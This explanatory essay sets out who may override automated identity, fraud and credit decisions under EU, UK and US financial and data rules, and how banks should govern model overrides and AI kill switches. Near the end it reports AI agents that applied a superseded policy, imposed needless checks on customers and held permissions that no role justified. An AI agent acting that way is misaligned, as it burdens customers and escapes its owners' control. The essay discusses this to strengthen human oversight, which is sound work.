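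When a remote biometric identification system identifies someone, the deployer must have at least two competent people separately verify each match before acting on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control. Rite Aid's system for spotting suspected shoplifters would probably have fallen under this rule if its shops had been in the EU. Acting on all 900 alerts from a single image would then have required at least 1,800 human checks.

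The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to the uses discussed here. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Which identity systems are high-risk

Most automated identity decisions seem to fall outside the high-risk list in Annex III of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024. The entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who she claims to be, such as the one-to-one face check in a banking app. The preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that such checks are likely to have a minor impact on people's rights. That may be true of unlocking a phone, but a courier can lose his work after a failed check.

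A search for duplicate accounts is harder to classify, because it compares one face with many. The AI Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. An applicant who takes a selfie to open an account is actively involved, so the search is probably outside the definition too. If so, NIST's rule is stricter than the Act, because it requires a person to review such a match before a provider refuses enrolment.

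Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. A system that freezes an ordinary bank account because of a fraud score does not match any other entry either, so Article 14 would not entitle the customer to a human reviewer. Banks still have separate duties under financial regulation.

Cybersecurity has no general exemption. The preamble excludes biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and data protection, and it does not treat components used solely for cybersecurity as "safety components" of critical infrastructure. These passages help the vendor of a face check or of a firewall at a power station, but they do not mention software that scores employees.

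A security system is most likely to be classed as high-risk because it monitors employees. The employment entry covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate people's behaviour at work, or to make decisions about ending their contracts. An insider-risk score, such as the one that flagged the engineer with the 40 files, fits the first part of that description quite well. Its vendor could argue that the system protects data and does not manage staff, but that argument is weaker if the product ranks named employees and sends the list to their managers.

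The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not systems that profile people, as an insider-risk score almost certainly does. A sign-in check verifies the employee's identity rather than assessing their behavior, so it probably falls outside the entry unless the employer reuses its records to judge staff.

The employment entry also covers work that people find through platforms. Software that closes a driver's account would therefore probably be high-risk, while software that closes a passenger's account for the same suspected fraud would not.

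### An agent that nobody can stop

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) claims that an AI agent fails Article 14 if no human has the power to stop it, even if nobody ever attacks it. This is right for a high-risk agent with no working means of interruption, because the provider has left out something the article requires, but it is too broad for other agents.

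Article 14 applies only if the agent has a high-risk use. The three consultants had deployed agents to check the identity of new customers for a consumer credit product. Those agents would probably fall outside Annex III if they only confirmed identities or looked for fraud, but they would fall within it if they also helped to assess creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires the provider to make intervention possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and Article 26 requires the deployer to give someone the authority to intervene. Guda and colleagues also merge these two duties when they read Article 14 as requiring that overseers hold actual authority to halt the system. If an agent had a working stop button but the deployer had assigned nobody to press it, the deployer would be in breach, not the provider.

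It is harder to say what counts as stopping, since a revoked agent may keep working until its token expires. The Act sets no time limit for a halt. A provider might argue that a five-minute delay is acceptable for an agent that sorts documents, but could hardly argue the same for one that rejects loan applicants.

The agents in the paper resolved about four in five cases automatically on the same day. If the system ran in the EU and refused customers without human involvement, Article 22 of the GDPR could already apply to those refusals, even if someone had the power to stop the agents.

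### Four cases

The table assumes that a private company's software acts alone in each case. The AI Act column shows the position from December 2027.

| Case | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank closes a customer's account for suspected fraud | Unlawful without an exception, so a person able to keep the account open should decide first | Generally allowed, if the customer can get a proper human review afterwards | Probably not high-risk |
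| An employer locks out an employee | Probably not significant if it lasts an hour; probably significant if it costs her pay or her job | Same test of significance; if she passes it, she can demand a human review | A sign-in check is probably outside the list; an insider-risk score may be inside it |
| A user fails a one-to-one face check | If the effect is significant, needs an exception and also explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | If the effect is significant, stricter conditions apply than for other data | Not high-risk as biometric identification; the employment entry may still apply to workers |
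| A company revokes an AI agent's access | Does not apply, unless the revocation seriously affects a person who depends on the agent | Same as in the EU | People must be able to stop the agent if its own use is high-risk |

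## How banks govern the overriding of models

US bank supervisors have issued guidance on overriding models since at least 1997, mostly for credit scoring. Much of it applies easily to identity decisions, because it covers how to count overrides, record the reasons for them and check how they turned out. In April 2026 the supervisors withdrew a large part of this guidance.

### Low-side and high-side overrides

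A credit score ranks applicants by the risk that they will not repay, and the bank sets a cut-off score for acceptance. In a low-side override, the bank accepts an applicant who scored below the cut-off. In a high-side override, it rejects one who scored at or above it. In an identity system, lifting a block is like a low-side override, and blocking a session that the software allowed is like a high-side override.

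Banks generally make high-side overrides when they learn something bad about the applicant, according to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many US banks. But the manual explains that a bank may not refuse credit because of a fraud alert on an applicant's credit report, and must instead verify the applicant's identity by specified methods.

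The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sorted overrides into three types by reason in its bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). Informational overrides rest on facts that the model lacks, such as large deposits at the same bank. Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". Policy overrides apply a special rule that management has made for certain kinds of application, so they are closer to standing exceptions than to overrides.

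Staff record the reason for each override as a code so that the bank can later compare results. Banks typically track overrides by reason, sales channel, score band and the analyst who approved the credit, according to the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners. In 1997 the OCC wanted banks to phase out any type of override that they could not show to be effective. An identity team that records only "user verified" for every lifted block would have no types of override to compare, so it could not tell which to phase out.

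### Rates and limits

The OCC recommended that banks calculate separate rates for low-side and high-side overrides. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom the bank accepted, and the high-side rate is the share of applicants above it whom the bank refused.

Some banks lowered their reported override rates by using a band of scores instead of a single cut-off. They sent everyone who scored between, for example, 190 and 210 to an analyst and left those decisions out of the override count. If analysts accepted 150 of 300 applicants in the band, the bank reported none of the 150 as overrides. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told banks to use the upper score, 210, as the cut-off, which makes all 150 low-side overrides. A security team could similarly hide its overrides by sending every "medium" sign-in to an analyst and calling the results ordinary decisions.

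The OCC told banks to set maximum override rates but gave no figure. An undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline mentions a 10% guideline that OCC examiners supposedly used, and warns lenders not to rely on it because nobody had written it down. A single figure would make little sense, since the right rate depends on the product and how the bank uses the score. Rates may also rise for good reason while staff get used to a new system.

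In *Scoring and Modeling*, another chapter of its credit card manual, the FDIC compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off score. But it also tells examiners to be suspicious when a bank reports no exceptions to its lending policy, because the policy may be too vague for anything to breach it.

Override rates alone do not show whether the overrides were good decisions. The OCC's handbook suggests comparing applicants accepted with scores just below the cut-off to those who scored just above it. In theory, the first group should do better, because staff picked them individually for reasons the score did not reflect.

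The handbook's own sample figures fail this test. The handbook doesn't state the cut-off, but it is presumably 650, the score at which the share of applicants accepted falls from 89% to 15%. If so, the bank refused 110 of the 1,160 applicants who passed (9%) and accepted 72 of the 572 who failed (13%). Of the loans just below the cut-off, 8% went bad, compared with 5% of those just above it. The bank also accepted two applicants with scores under 600, and both loans went bad.

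### Fair-lending review

Overrides can also be discriminatory. The OCC reasoned in 1997 that if the score alone decides, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so different results do not amount to disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic). Once staff can overrule the score, the bank has to explain their choices.

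Suppose a white applicant and a Black applicant both score 640, ten points below the cutoff. An analyst accepts the white applicant because she explained a late payment, but refuses the Black applicant, whom nobody asked about his. The OCC told its examiners to look for such pairs by comparing low-scorers accepted from one group with applicants refused from another who had similar scores. They could make the same comparison for high-side overrides. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Examination Handbook* (2007) had examiners ask for the number of overrides of each type and any guidance staff had received on overriding.

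An identity team could run this check on its own records. If half the people in one group who fail a face check regain access by calling the help desk, but only a third of those in another group do, the team should find out whether its staff ask both groups the same questions.

From 21 July 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) no longer recognises liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than others. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose liability for it. Comparing overrides is mainly a test for disparate treatment, which remains illegal. But Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional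 discrimination. A difference in override rates is only circumstantial evidence.

### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the broader guidance on models in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017 as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", or critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. It depended on three things:

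- **Incentives.** People challenge a model more readily if they did not build it and if their pay does not depend on approving it.
- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to find its faults.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers.

The agencies suggested judging influence by results, such as a record of models the bank changed after a challenge. A review team that has written 50 critical reports without changing anything is competent but has no influence.

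They also warned against relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users rarely question results that benefit them. The head of retail banking will probably complain about a fraud model that turns away good customers, but may not notice for a long time that it accepts too many thieves.

Under SR 11-7, users could set aside a model's output in a particular case, while control staff, who were meant to be independent of those users, "should have the authority to restrict the use of models". If control staff found serious faults in a fraud model, for example, they could bar the bank from using it for remote applications until the developers had fixed it. They could also let a bank use a model before its full validation, the formal test of whether it works, but only temporarily and within limits such as a deadline. A security team can easily confuse the power to override a single output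 with the power to restrict a model's use, and a CISO who runs the sign-in service and also decides when to suspend its rules holds both.

The agencies covered overrides in a single paragraph of the section on monitoring. They defined overrides as cases in which users ignore, alter or reverse a model's output on the basis of expert judgment. They regarded each one as a sign that the model has limitations or is not working as intended, and told banks to document overrides, examine the reasons for them and track the results. They said a model often needs revision if its override rate is high or if overriding consistently improves performance.

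The credit-scoring documents treat frequent overrides mainly as a lack of staff discipline, while SR 11-7 treats them mainly as evidence against the model. A bank needs to know how the overrides turned out to tell which explanation is right.

### What 80 overrides can show

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 online account applications. Its fraud model passes 800 applicants and fails 200. Staff overrule it 80 times, accepting 60 applicants who failed and refusing 20 who passed. The overall override rate is 8%, but staff accept 30% of the applicants the model failed (the low-side override rate) and refuse only 2.5% of those it passed (the high-side rate).

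In this invented example, the bank set its cut-off so that about 5% of applicants who only just pass are impostors. The model estimated an average risk of 20% for the 200 applicants who failed, and the same for the 60 of them whom staff accepted. If staff had no useful information, about 12 of those 60 should be impostors. The table shows how the bank might interpret different results.

| Impostors among the 60 accepted | What it suggests about the model | What it suggests about the reviewers |
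|---|---|---|
| 2 (3%) | It is failing honest applicants whom a person can identify | They have information that the model lacks |
| 7 (12%) | It may be missing something useful | They may be choosing better than chance, but they accept more risk than the bank intended |
| 12 (20%) | Its risk estimates look accurate | They are adding nothing |
| 24 (40%) | It may be underestimating the risk of these applicants | Impostors may be deceiving or bribing them |

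Sixty cases are too few to show small differences in reviewers' skill. Reviewers who chose at random would let in seven or fewer impostors about 7% of the time, so a bank whose reviewers let in seven should wait for more data before concluding that they did better than chance.

The reason codes help the bank decide what to do next. If there were only two impostors and 45 of the 60 overrides carry the code "recently moved", the model probably relies on out-of-date addresses, and the bank should correct that for everyone. If the reasons are all different, the bank should keep the reviewers, because no single correction would replace them.

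Results for individual analysts can also show that a poor average is mostly due to one person. Suppose 12 of the 60 accepted applicants were impostors, and one analyst accepted 15 of the 60, including nine of the impostors. The other analysts accepted 45 applicants, of whom three, or about 7%, were impostors. That is close to the rate among applicants who only just pass, so most of the analysts were doing well even though the average made them all look useless. The first analyst may be careless or corrupt, but he may also have received the hardest cases, so the bank should review his cases before blaming him.

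The 20 high-side overrides are harder to judge because rejected applicants usually leave no further record. The bank could invite all 20 applicants to bring their documents to a branch. If 15 came and proved who they were, at least three-quarters of the refusals would have been false rejections. The other five might be impostors or might have opened accounts elsewhere.

Overrides can also mislead the people who test the model. Only two of the 60 customers whom staff accepted despite failing scores were impostors, a fraud rate of 3%. An analyst who did not know that staff had hand-picked these customers might conclude that the bank could safely lower its cut-off. But if the model correctly predicted 40 impostors among all 200 applicants with failing scores, then 38 were among the 140 whom staff did not accept, a rate of 27%. The FDIC warns that overrides can seriously compromise validation,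 and its examiners check whether banks drop exception codes in a way that distorts the comparison.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). The new guidance does not contain the word "override". *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists override analysis among the detailed discussions that the agencies removed.

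| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Document them, examine the reasons and track the results | Not mentioned |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to get changes made |
| Restricting a model | Control staff should have the authority to do it | Limits on use are one possible control for a model not yet validated |
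| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
| Banks mainly concerned | Assets of $1 billion or more (FDIC version) | Assets above $30 billion |

A few general provisions could still cover overrides. The agencies say that documentation can help banks track "exceptions", and that a failing model may need "overlays", which are adjustments to its output. They also want banks to compare a model's output with real outcomes. Banks could include their overrides in that comparison, but the agencies don't tell them to.

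The new guidance is explicitly non-binding, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies would therefore not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance by keeping no record of its overrides, but they could still act against it if those overrides led to serious losses or discrimination.

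The OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on the same day, as it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). This removed the instruction to set maximum rates, the rule on cut-off bands and the method for comparing overrides across groups. Some of this survives elsewhere. The OCC's credit card handbook, which is not on its list of withdrawn documents, still defines both kinds of override and notes that banks generally limit them. However, it refers readers to the 1997 and 2011 bulletins, which the OCC has now withdrawn. FDIC examiners have a credit card manual, which the FDIC's *Credit Card Lending* calls their primary reference for credit card banks. The handbook and the manual both mention fraud scores, but neither was written for sign-in systems or for identity checks outside card lending.

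The lost passages were short and did not depend on anything specific to banking. A security leader can still use them as a template, but she can no longer cite them as a current expectation of bank supervisors.

### Which identity systems count as models

Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The 2011 definition did not require complexity and also covered mathematical theories. The new one excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that do not use such theory. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It does not classify identity systems, so the table below is an interpretation.

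| System | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| Fraud score for new accounts | Almost certainly, since it estimates a probability and fraud costs the bank money |
| Face comparison based on machine learning | Probably, since it produces a similarity score by statistical means |
| Vendor's sign-in risk level | Probably, if "medium" stands for an estimated probability |
| Policy that requires a second factor at "medium" | No, because it is a fixed rule, though the score behind it may be covered |
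| Match against a list of stolen passwords | No |
| AI agent that examines documents and accepts or rejects customers | No, if it is generative or agentic |

Even a system that counts as a model may receive little attention. The agencies now define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 text covered adverse consequences generally, including damage to a bank's reputation. Banks may treat a model as immaterial, based on its purpose and its importance to business decisions, and then do little more than monitor it. The face check that failed one group four times as often might count as immaterial, because its mistakes cost the company little. A bank that followed the guidance closely could therefore overlook the cases where the ethical grounds for an override are strongest.

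The guidance also covers software bought from a vendor. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code and method, but still recommend that the bank validate the product and monitor its results. A bank that cannot recompute Microsoft's risk levels could still count how many of the sign-ins it blocked were legitimate, and use that count to justify an adjustment.

AI agents are the most awkward exclusion from the guidance, because they can make the same decisions as a fraud score that it covers. The agencies leave each bank to govern agents through its general risk management, and in April 2026 they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI. The guidance also excludes fixed rules. If a bank replaced its fraud score with 40 rules that refused the same customers, the guidance would no longer apply, although staff would have just as many refusals to review.

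The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set a wider scope in SS1/23, its 2023 supervisory statement on model risk for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, which could include those 40 rules.

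## The security officer's powers in regulated financial firms

Guidance on models leaves each bank to choose who may overrule a model, but cybersecurity rules for financial firms require a firm to name a security officer. Two American rules let that officer approve a substitute for a required identity control such as the second factor at sign-in. Neither rule expressly lets the officer overrule a single automated decision.

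### New York's Part 500

23 NYCRR Part 500 is the cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial firms licensed in New York. Its current version, set by the New York Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), defines the chief information security officer (CISO) as the qualified person who oversees and implements the firm's cybersecurity program and enforces its cybersecurity policy. The CISO may work for an outside provider, but the firm remains responsible for compliance and must appoint a senior member of its own staff to direct and oversee that provider.

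The CISO reports to the board in writing at least once a year. She must also promptly tell the board or senior officers about material issues, such as significant changes to the program. Suspending the sign-in policy for a whole bank would probably be a material issue, but unblocking one traveller would not.

Earlier drafts of the amendment gave the CISO more authority. The June 2023 version, as quoted in BakerHostetler's *NYDFS Issues Revised Proposed Second Amendment to Its Cybersecurity Regulation*, required a CISO to have "adequate authority" to ensure that the firm managed its cybersecurity risks, including the ability to direct sufficient resources. The final definition dropped both requirements. The department made the board responsible for confirming that resources are sufficient, because commenters pointed out that CISOs do not usually allocate money across a company, according to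 Inside Privacy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Second Amendment to Cybersecurity Regulation*. The original wording addressed a reasonable concern. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New NYDFS Regulations Elevate the Role of the Chief Information Security Officer* notes that many heads of security are not among a firm's most senior executives and report, often indirectly, to the head of information, technology or risk.

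What remains is a set of specific powers to approve substitutes for particular controls.

| Required control | What the CISO may approve in writing | Review at least yearly? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Controls that are reasonably equivalent or more secure | Yes |
| Automatic blocking of common passwords (large firms) | Equivalent or more secure controls, if blocking is infeasible | Yes |
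| Device monitoring and central logging (large firms) | Equivalent or more secure controls | Not stated |
| Encryption of stored private data | Effective alternatives, if encryption is infeasible | Yes |
| Encryption of private data sent over external networks | Nothing | Not applicable |

The CISO used to have a power in the last row too. The department removed it because it knew of no alternative as good as encryption, according to Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023).

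The CISO's power over multi-factor authentication matters most for identity decisions. Since 1 November 2025, the rule has required anyone who uses a firm's information systems to give at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a security key. JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* points out that this includes customers who sign in to an online portal. The smallest firms have a narrower duty, but they need not appoint a CISO, and a firm without one cannot use substitutes. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), the department's reasoning is that firms with fairly ordinary systems should be able to turn on multi-factor authentication everywhere.

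A CISO may approve a substitute that combines several weaker checks. The department's published answers list some of these checks, according to Mondaq's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs*. One is a device identifier that lacks cryptographic proof that the user holds the device. It does not qualify as a factor on its own, but could be combined with other security controls.

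### Varying a control and overruling a decision

The 2023 amendment also affects the sign-in policy described at the start, under which the software requires a second factor only when a session looks risky. Part 500 used to allow this as one option, under the name "risk-based authentication," but the amendment deleted both the term and the option. A New York bank with such a policy would now need another way to comply. It might be able to count the employee's laptop as one of her two factors, which the department has said may be acceptable in some circumstances, or its CISO could approve the arrangement in writing as reasonably equivalent.

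Suppose the employee locked out in her hotel works for this bank. What its staff may do for her depends on why she is locked out:

- If she can supply a second factor but the software blocks her because of her risk score, an analyst can dismiss the risk. Part 500 neither forbids this nor reserves it for the CISO.
- If she has lost her phone, nobody may let her in for a day with only her password. Even the CISO can approve only a control that is reasonably equivalent, and a single prohibited act can violate the regulation.
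- If the CISO has already approved a substitute, such as the laptop's identifier combined with a video call, an analyst can apply it to her.

The chief information security officer (CISO) exercises power mainly through standing exceptions. She decides in advance which proofs of identity are acceptable, and someone else applies that decision to the employee. Her decision becomes a policy override if she approves a new substitute because the existing rule has just locked people out.

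The CISO cannot leave the rest entirely to her staff. In comments quoted by BakerHostetler, the department said that oversight "does not mean direct supervision", but that she should at least know what others are doing and confirm that it complies. With thousands of overrides a month, she could meet that standard only by reviewing counts and samples.

Part 500 deals much more with unauthorized access than with wrongful lockouts. It requires firms to end access promptly when someone leaves, but sets no deadline for restoring access to someone whose leaving date was mistyped. However, its definition of a risk assessment includes cybersecurity risks to individuals and consumers. A CISO could argue that wrongful lockouts are among those risks and that she should plan for them. That argument would help her get a fallback approved, but it would not entitle her to readmit the whistleblowing engineer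 on ethical grounds.

The regulation's rules on incident response come closest to allocating override powers. They require a firm's plan to define "clear roles, responsibilities and levels of decision-making authority". The plan is the obvious place to record who may shut off the sign-in service during an attack, though the firm chooses the person. It has to cover only cybersecurity events, so a plan could comply without covering a faulty model that locks out honest customers.

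Examiners look at the reasons for a substitute as well as the signature. Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance* (2026) says they often focus on whether the substitute is reasonable. In September 2026 the department added that firms must be able to show how their risk assessment shaped their substitutes and their decisions to accept risk, according to Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance*. The department also listed undocumented risk decisions among common weaknesses. A CISO who approves the video call should therefore record which risk it addresses and why she considers it as good as a second factor.

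The New York Department of Financial Services' *Measures Regulated Entities Should Consider in a Heightened Cybersecurity Threat Environment* (2026) also suggests that firms consider requiring approval from IT staff when someone adds a new device for multi-factor authentication. Staff would approve the change before it takes effect rather than override a decision already made. The document creates no new legal duties.

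### The federal Safeguards Rule

The FTC's Safeguards Rule applies similar requirements to many nonbank financial businesses, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, an unofficial but continuously updated online copy, calls the person in charge of security the "Qualified Individual". As in New York, that person may work for an outside provider, but the business remains responsible.

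The rule requires multi-factor authentication for anyone who uses an information system, unless the Qualified Individual has approved in writing "reasonably equivalent or more secure access controls". The wording is nearly the same as New York's, but the section does not require a yearly review of that approval. The Qualified Individual can also approve alternatives to encryption for data in transit if encryption is infeasible, a power that New York's CISO has lost.

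The security officer must report to the board in writing at least once a year, and the report must cover matters such as control decisions and security events. A car dealer's board could therefore learn that she had replaced the second factor with another check, but not necessarily how many customers either check had rejected.

Like Part 500, the Safeguards Rule requires an incident plan with defined levels of decision-making authority but does not cover how to correct an individual lockout. Under both rules, an analyst's power to lift a block has to come from the firm's own policy.

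### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025, relies less on a single officer. Article 5 gives a firm's management body, usually its board, ultimate responsibility for managing technology risk. Article 6 requires all but the smallest firms to make an appropriately independent control function responsible for managing and overseeing that risk. Firms must also keep risk management, control and internal audit suitably separate.

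DORA does not require firms to have anyone with the title of CISO. If a bank makes its CISO the head of the control function, it will struggle to show that she is independent if she also runs the sign-in service. The bank could instead put the head of technology in charge of the service, who could then lift a faulty policy, and the CISO could object without judging her own work.

DORA also regulates the firm's arrangements rather than the outcome for one user. It requires firms to assign roles for different kinds of technology incident, but it does not specify who may unblock a customer. Because the board is ultimately responsible, directors should know whom they have authorized to override decisions, though they need not approve each override.

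In July 2026 the European Central Bank told eurozone banks to have plans against AI-enabled cyber threats by 31 October, according to Yubico's *What the European Central Bank's October 2026 AI cyber mandate means*. Yubico, which sells security keys, presents identity controls as the place to start, but says the ECB's demand concerns outcomes and does not prescribe particular technology.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime assigns responsibility to individuals. Regulators must approve the people who hold a bank's most senior posts, and each has a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person answers for. Cybersecurity generally falls under the chief operations function (SMF24), which is responsible for internal operations and technology.

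The holder of this function is often a chief operating officer, to whom the CISO reports. The CISO may then have every technical power over the sign-in service, while the statement the regulators hold is in the chief operating officer's name. If two executives share the function, their statements should make clear who is responsible for what.

A statement of responsibilities shows who answers for a system, but it doesn't by itself show an analyst whom to call. Suppose a face check starts rejecting customers at midnight. The statement might name the chief operating officer as responsible for technology, while the bank's internal policy lets the CISO suspend the check and the head of fraud restore it. If the policy doesn't assign these powers, staff may know who is responsible but have nobody authorized to act.

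### A named owner for the off switch

Bank staff seem to recognise this problem with AI. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) reports a survey of 230 US banking professionals by the compliance company Wolters Kluwer. About 72% said the area where they felt least prepared was either reporting AI failures to regulators or "kill switch" protocols for taking a model offline.

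That figure combines two worries. It does not show that 72% of banks lack a kill switch, or even that most respondents were mainly worried about one. The article also does not explain how Wolters Kluwer chose the respondents. Duffus and May both work for the company, which sells compliance products and advice to banks, so it has a commercial interest in banks feeling unprepared.

Their argument, which doesn't depend on the survey, is that a kill switch works only if a clear owner can take the model offline, the bank has defined what should trigger that decision, and someone is responsible for explaining the failure to the regulator. They prefer a named individual to a committee because a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. A model that makes 2,000 decisions an hour could make 6,000 more during the three hours a committee needs to assemble.

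The need to act quickly is a good reason to let one person stop a system, but a weaker reason to let that person decide alone whether to change or restart it, since the bank will usually have time to consult others once the fallback is running. Duffus and May also insist on that fallback. The kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers would never use it because switching off a failing model would stop the business.

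They write that regulators want a named person to be accountable when an AI capability goes wrong, which goes further than the rules described here. Part 500 and the Safeguards Rule require a named person for the security program, not an owner for each AI system. The federal model guidance excludes AI agents, as they acknowledge. Their proposal to appoint an owner for every model is therefore better understood as sensible management than as an existing duty. They recommend two voluntary references, NIST's AI risk management framework and a free framework for financial firms that the US Treasury worked on with the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body.

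*AI Governance for Banking CISOs* (IANS, 2026) similarly recommends recording who is accountable when an AI system takes a consequential action, and treating every AI agent as a privileged identity with its own account and a human owner. IANS, a firm that advises security teams, analysed nearly 290 of its exchanges with people in banking between December 2025 and April 2026, and found that few banks had developed a comprehensive framework for governing AI. These people had sought the firm's advice, so they may not represent banks in general.

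An owner can act only if she learns that something is wrong. In the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues deployed for a consumer credit product, the agents kept using a superseded policy and demanded extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. Internal review found the fault, not an attack or a security test. A trigger based only on fraud losses would probably have missed it, because unnecessary checks don't let fraudsters through. The bank would also need a trigger for false rejections, such as a sudden rise in the share of customers asked for more documents.

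The same deployment shows why an agent's permissions need an owner. Its agents ran on service accounts with far more access than any one task required, and reviewers found permissions that no role justified. The bank had designed its access reviews for human employees with job descriptions. If an agent has no owner, nobody can tell the reviewer which of its permissions to remove, and an engineer who revokes them all may not know what else will stop working.

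### What a vendor contract allows

Banks buy much of this software from outside companies, which may be the only ones able to take it offline. Duffus and May argue that a named owner inside the bank has no real authority if the contract never gave the bank the power she is supposed to use. They recommend terms that give the bank prompt notice of incidents, insight into the model and its data, and notice of model changes and of complaints that suggest a problem with the AI.

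All four terms give the bank information, but none lets it stop anything. A bank that wants an override needs further terms, such as the right to suspend the service, disregard its results without penalty and require the vendor to act within a fixed time. It also needs a right to see the evidence, or its reviewers will be in the same position as the Uber Eats support staff who could not see the face-check records.

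Many banks seem to have contracts that are too weak even for ordinary oversight. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) cites a survey that found only 58% of community and midsize banks have the right to audit their IT provider. DORA requires contracts for services that support critical or important functions to give the financial firm rights of access, inspection and audit, as well as an exit strategy.

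A firm remains responsible even when its contract with a vendor is weak. New York issued guidance on outside providers at the end of October 2025, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Guidance From NYDFS in Industry Letter Stressing Vendor Risk Management and Oversight*. In a consultancy's summary of the guidance, quoted by PYMNTS, a bank can outsource its operations but not its responsibility for managing risk.

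The contract matters more when the vendor controls the refusal as well as the score. If the vendor only supplies a score and the bank sets the rule for refusing applicants, the bank can change that rule without the vendor's help. If the vendor's software also refuses the applicant and closes the application, the bank may have to ask the vendor to stop.

Suppose a fault causes a vendor's software to wrongly refuse 30 applicants an hour from 6 p.m. on Friday, and the vendor doesn't have to respond under the contract until 9 a.m. on Monday. By then the software will have wrongly refused 1,890 people. If the bank had kept control of the final step, its fraud manager could have sent applicants to another check within 20 minutes of the fault, after about ten wrongful refusals. Keeping that step in the bank's own system may be more useful than a strongly worded right to suspend the service, because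 nobody has to reach the vendor at the weekend.

### One bank's allocation of powers

There seems to be no published example of a bank that formally lets its CISO override identity decisions on ethical grounds, though some may do so in internal policies. The table shows how an invented New York bank could allocate this power. Its CISO runs the sign-in service and reports to the chief operating officer, and its chief risk officer is independent of both. The bank has kept control of the final step in its vendor's identity checks.

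| What the software does | Who may overrule it | Who must be told | Who can reverse the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an employee's sign-in | Identity analyst on duty, if she passes multi-factor authentication or an approved substitute | The employee and her manager | Head of the identity team |
| Applies a faulty sign-in policy to all staff | CISO or her deputy, within the limits of Part 500 | Chief risk officer; the board too, if the change is significant | Chief risk officer |
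| Freezes a customer's account for suspected fraud | Fraud reviewer who can see the evidence | The customer | Head of fraud |
| Refuses new customers because of a vendor's faulty score | Head of fraud, by sending them to another check | The vendor, the CISO and the staff who oversee models | Chief risk officer |
| Fails one group's face checks more often | CISO, by accepting another strong proof; changing the check itself also needs legal and compliance approval | The board's risk committee | Chief risk officer, with compliance approval |
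| Withdraws an employee's access after she copies evidence of wrongdoing | CISO, by preserving the files and stopping managers from using the risk score against her | An outside lawyer, but not the managers she accuses | Chair of the board's audit committee, on the lawyer's advice |
| Lets an AI agent go on working despite signs of a fault | Any security engineer on duty, by revoking its access | The agent's named owner and the CISO | The owner and the CISO together |
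| Keeps the sign-in service running during an attack | CISO or her deputy, under the incident plan | Chief executive and board; the New York regulator within 72 hours of finding that a reportable incident has occurred | Chief executive, after hearing from the chief risk officer |

The second column lists the CISO in only some rows. Analysts and fraud reviewers handle individual cases because they can see the evidence and are there when the customer calls. The CISO acts when a policy is at fault, when someone needs protection from managers, or when an attack threatens the whole service.

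Stopping an AI agent is deliberately easier than restarting it. An engineer who wrongly stops an agent that sorts applications may delay a few hundred of them for an hour, while one who hesitates to stop a faulty agent could let it refuse them all. The same rule would be bad for an agent that engineers cannot safely stop partway through a task.

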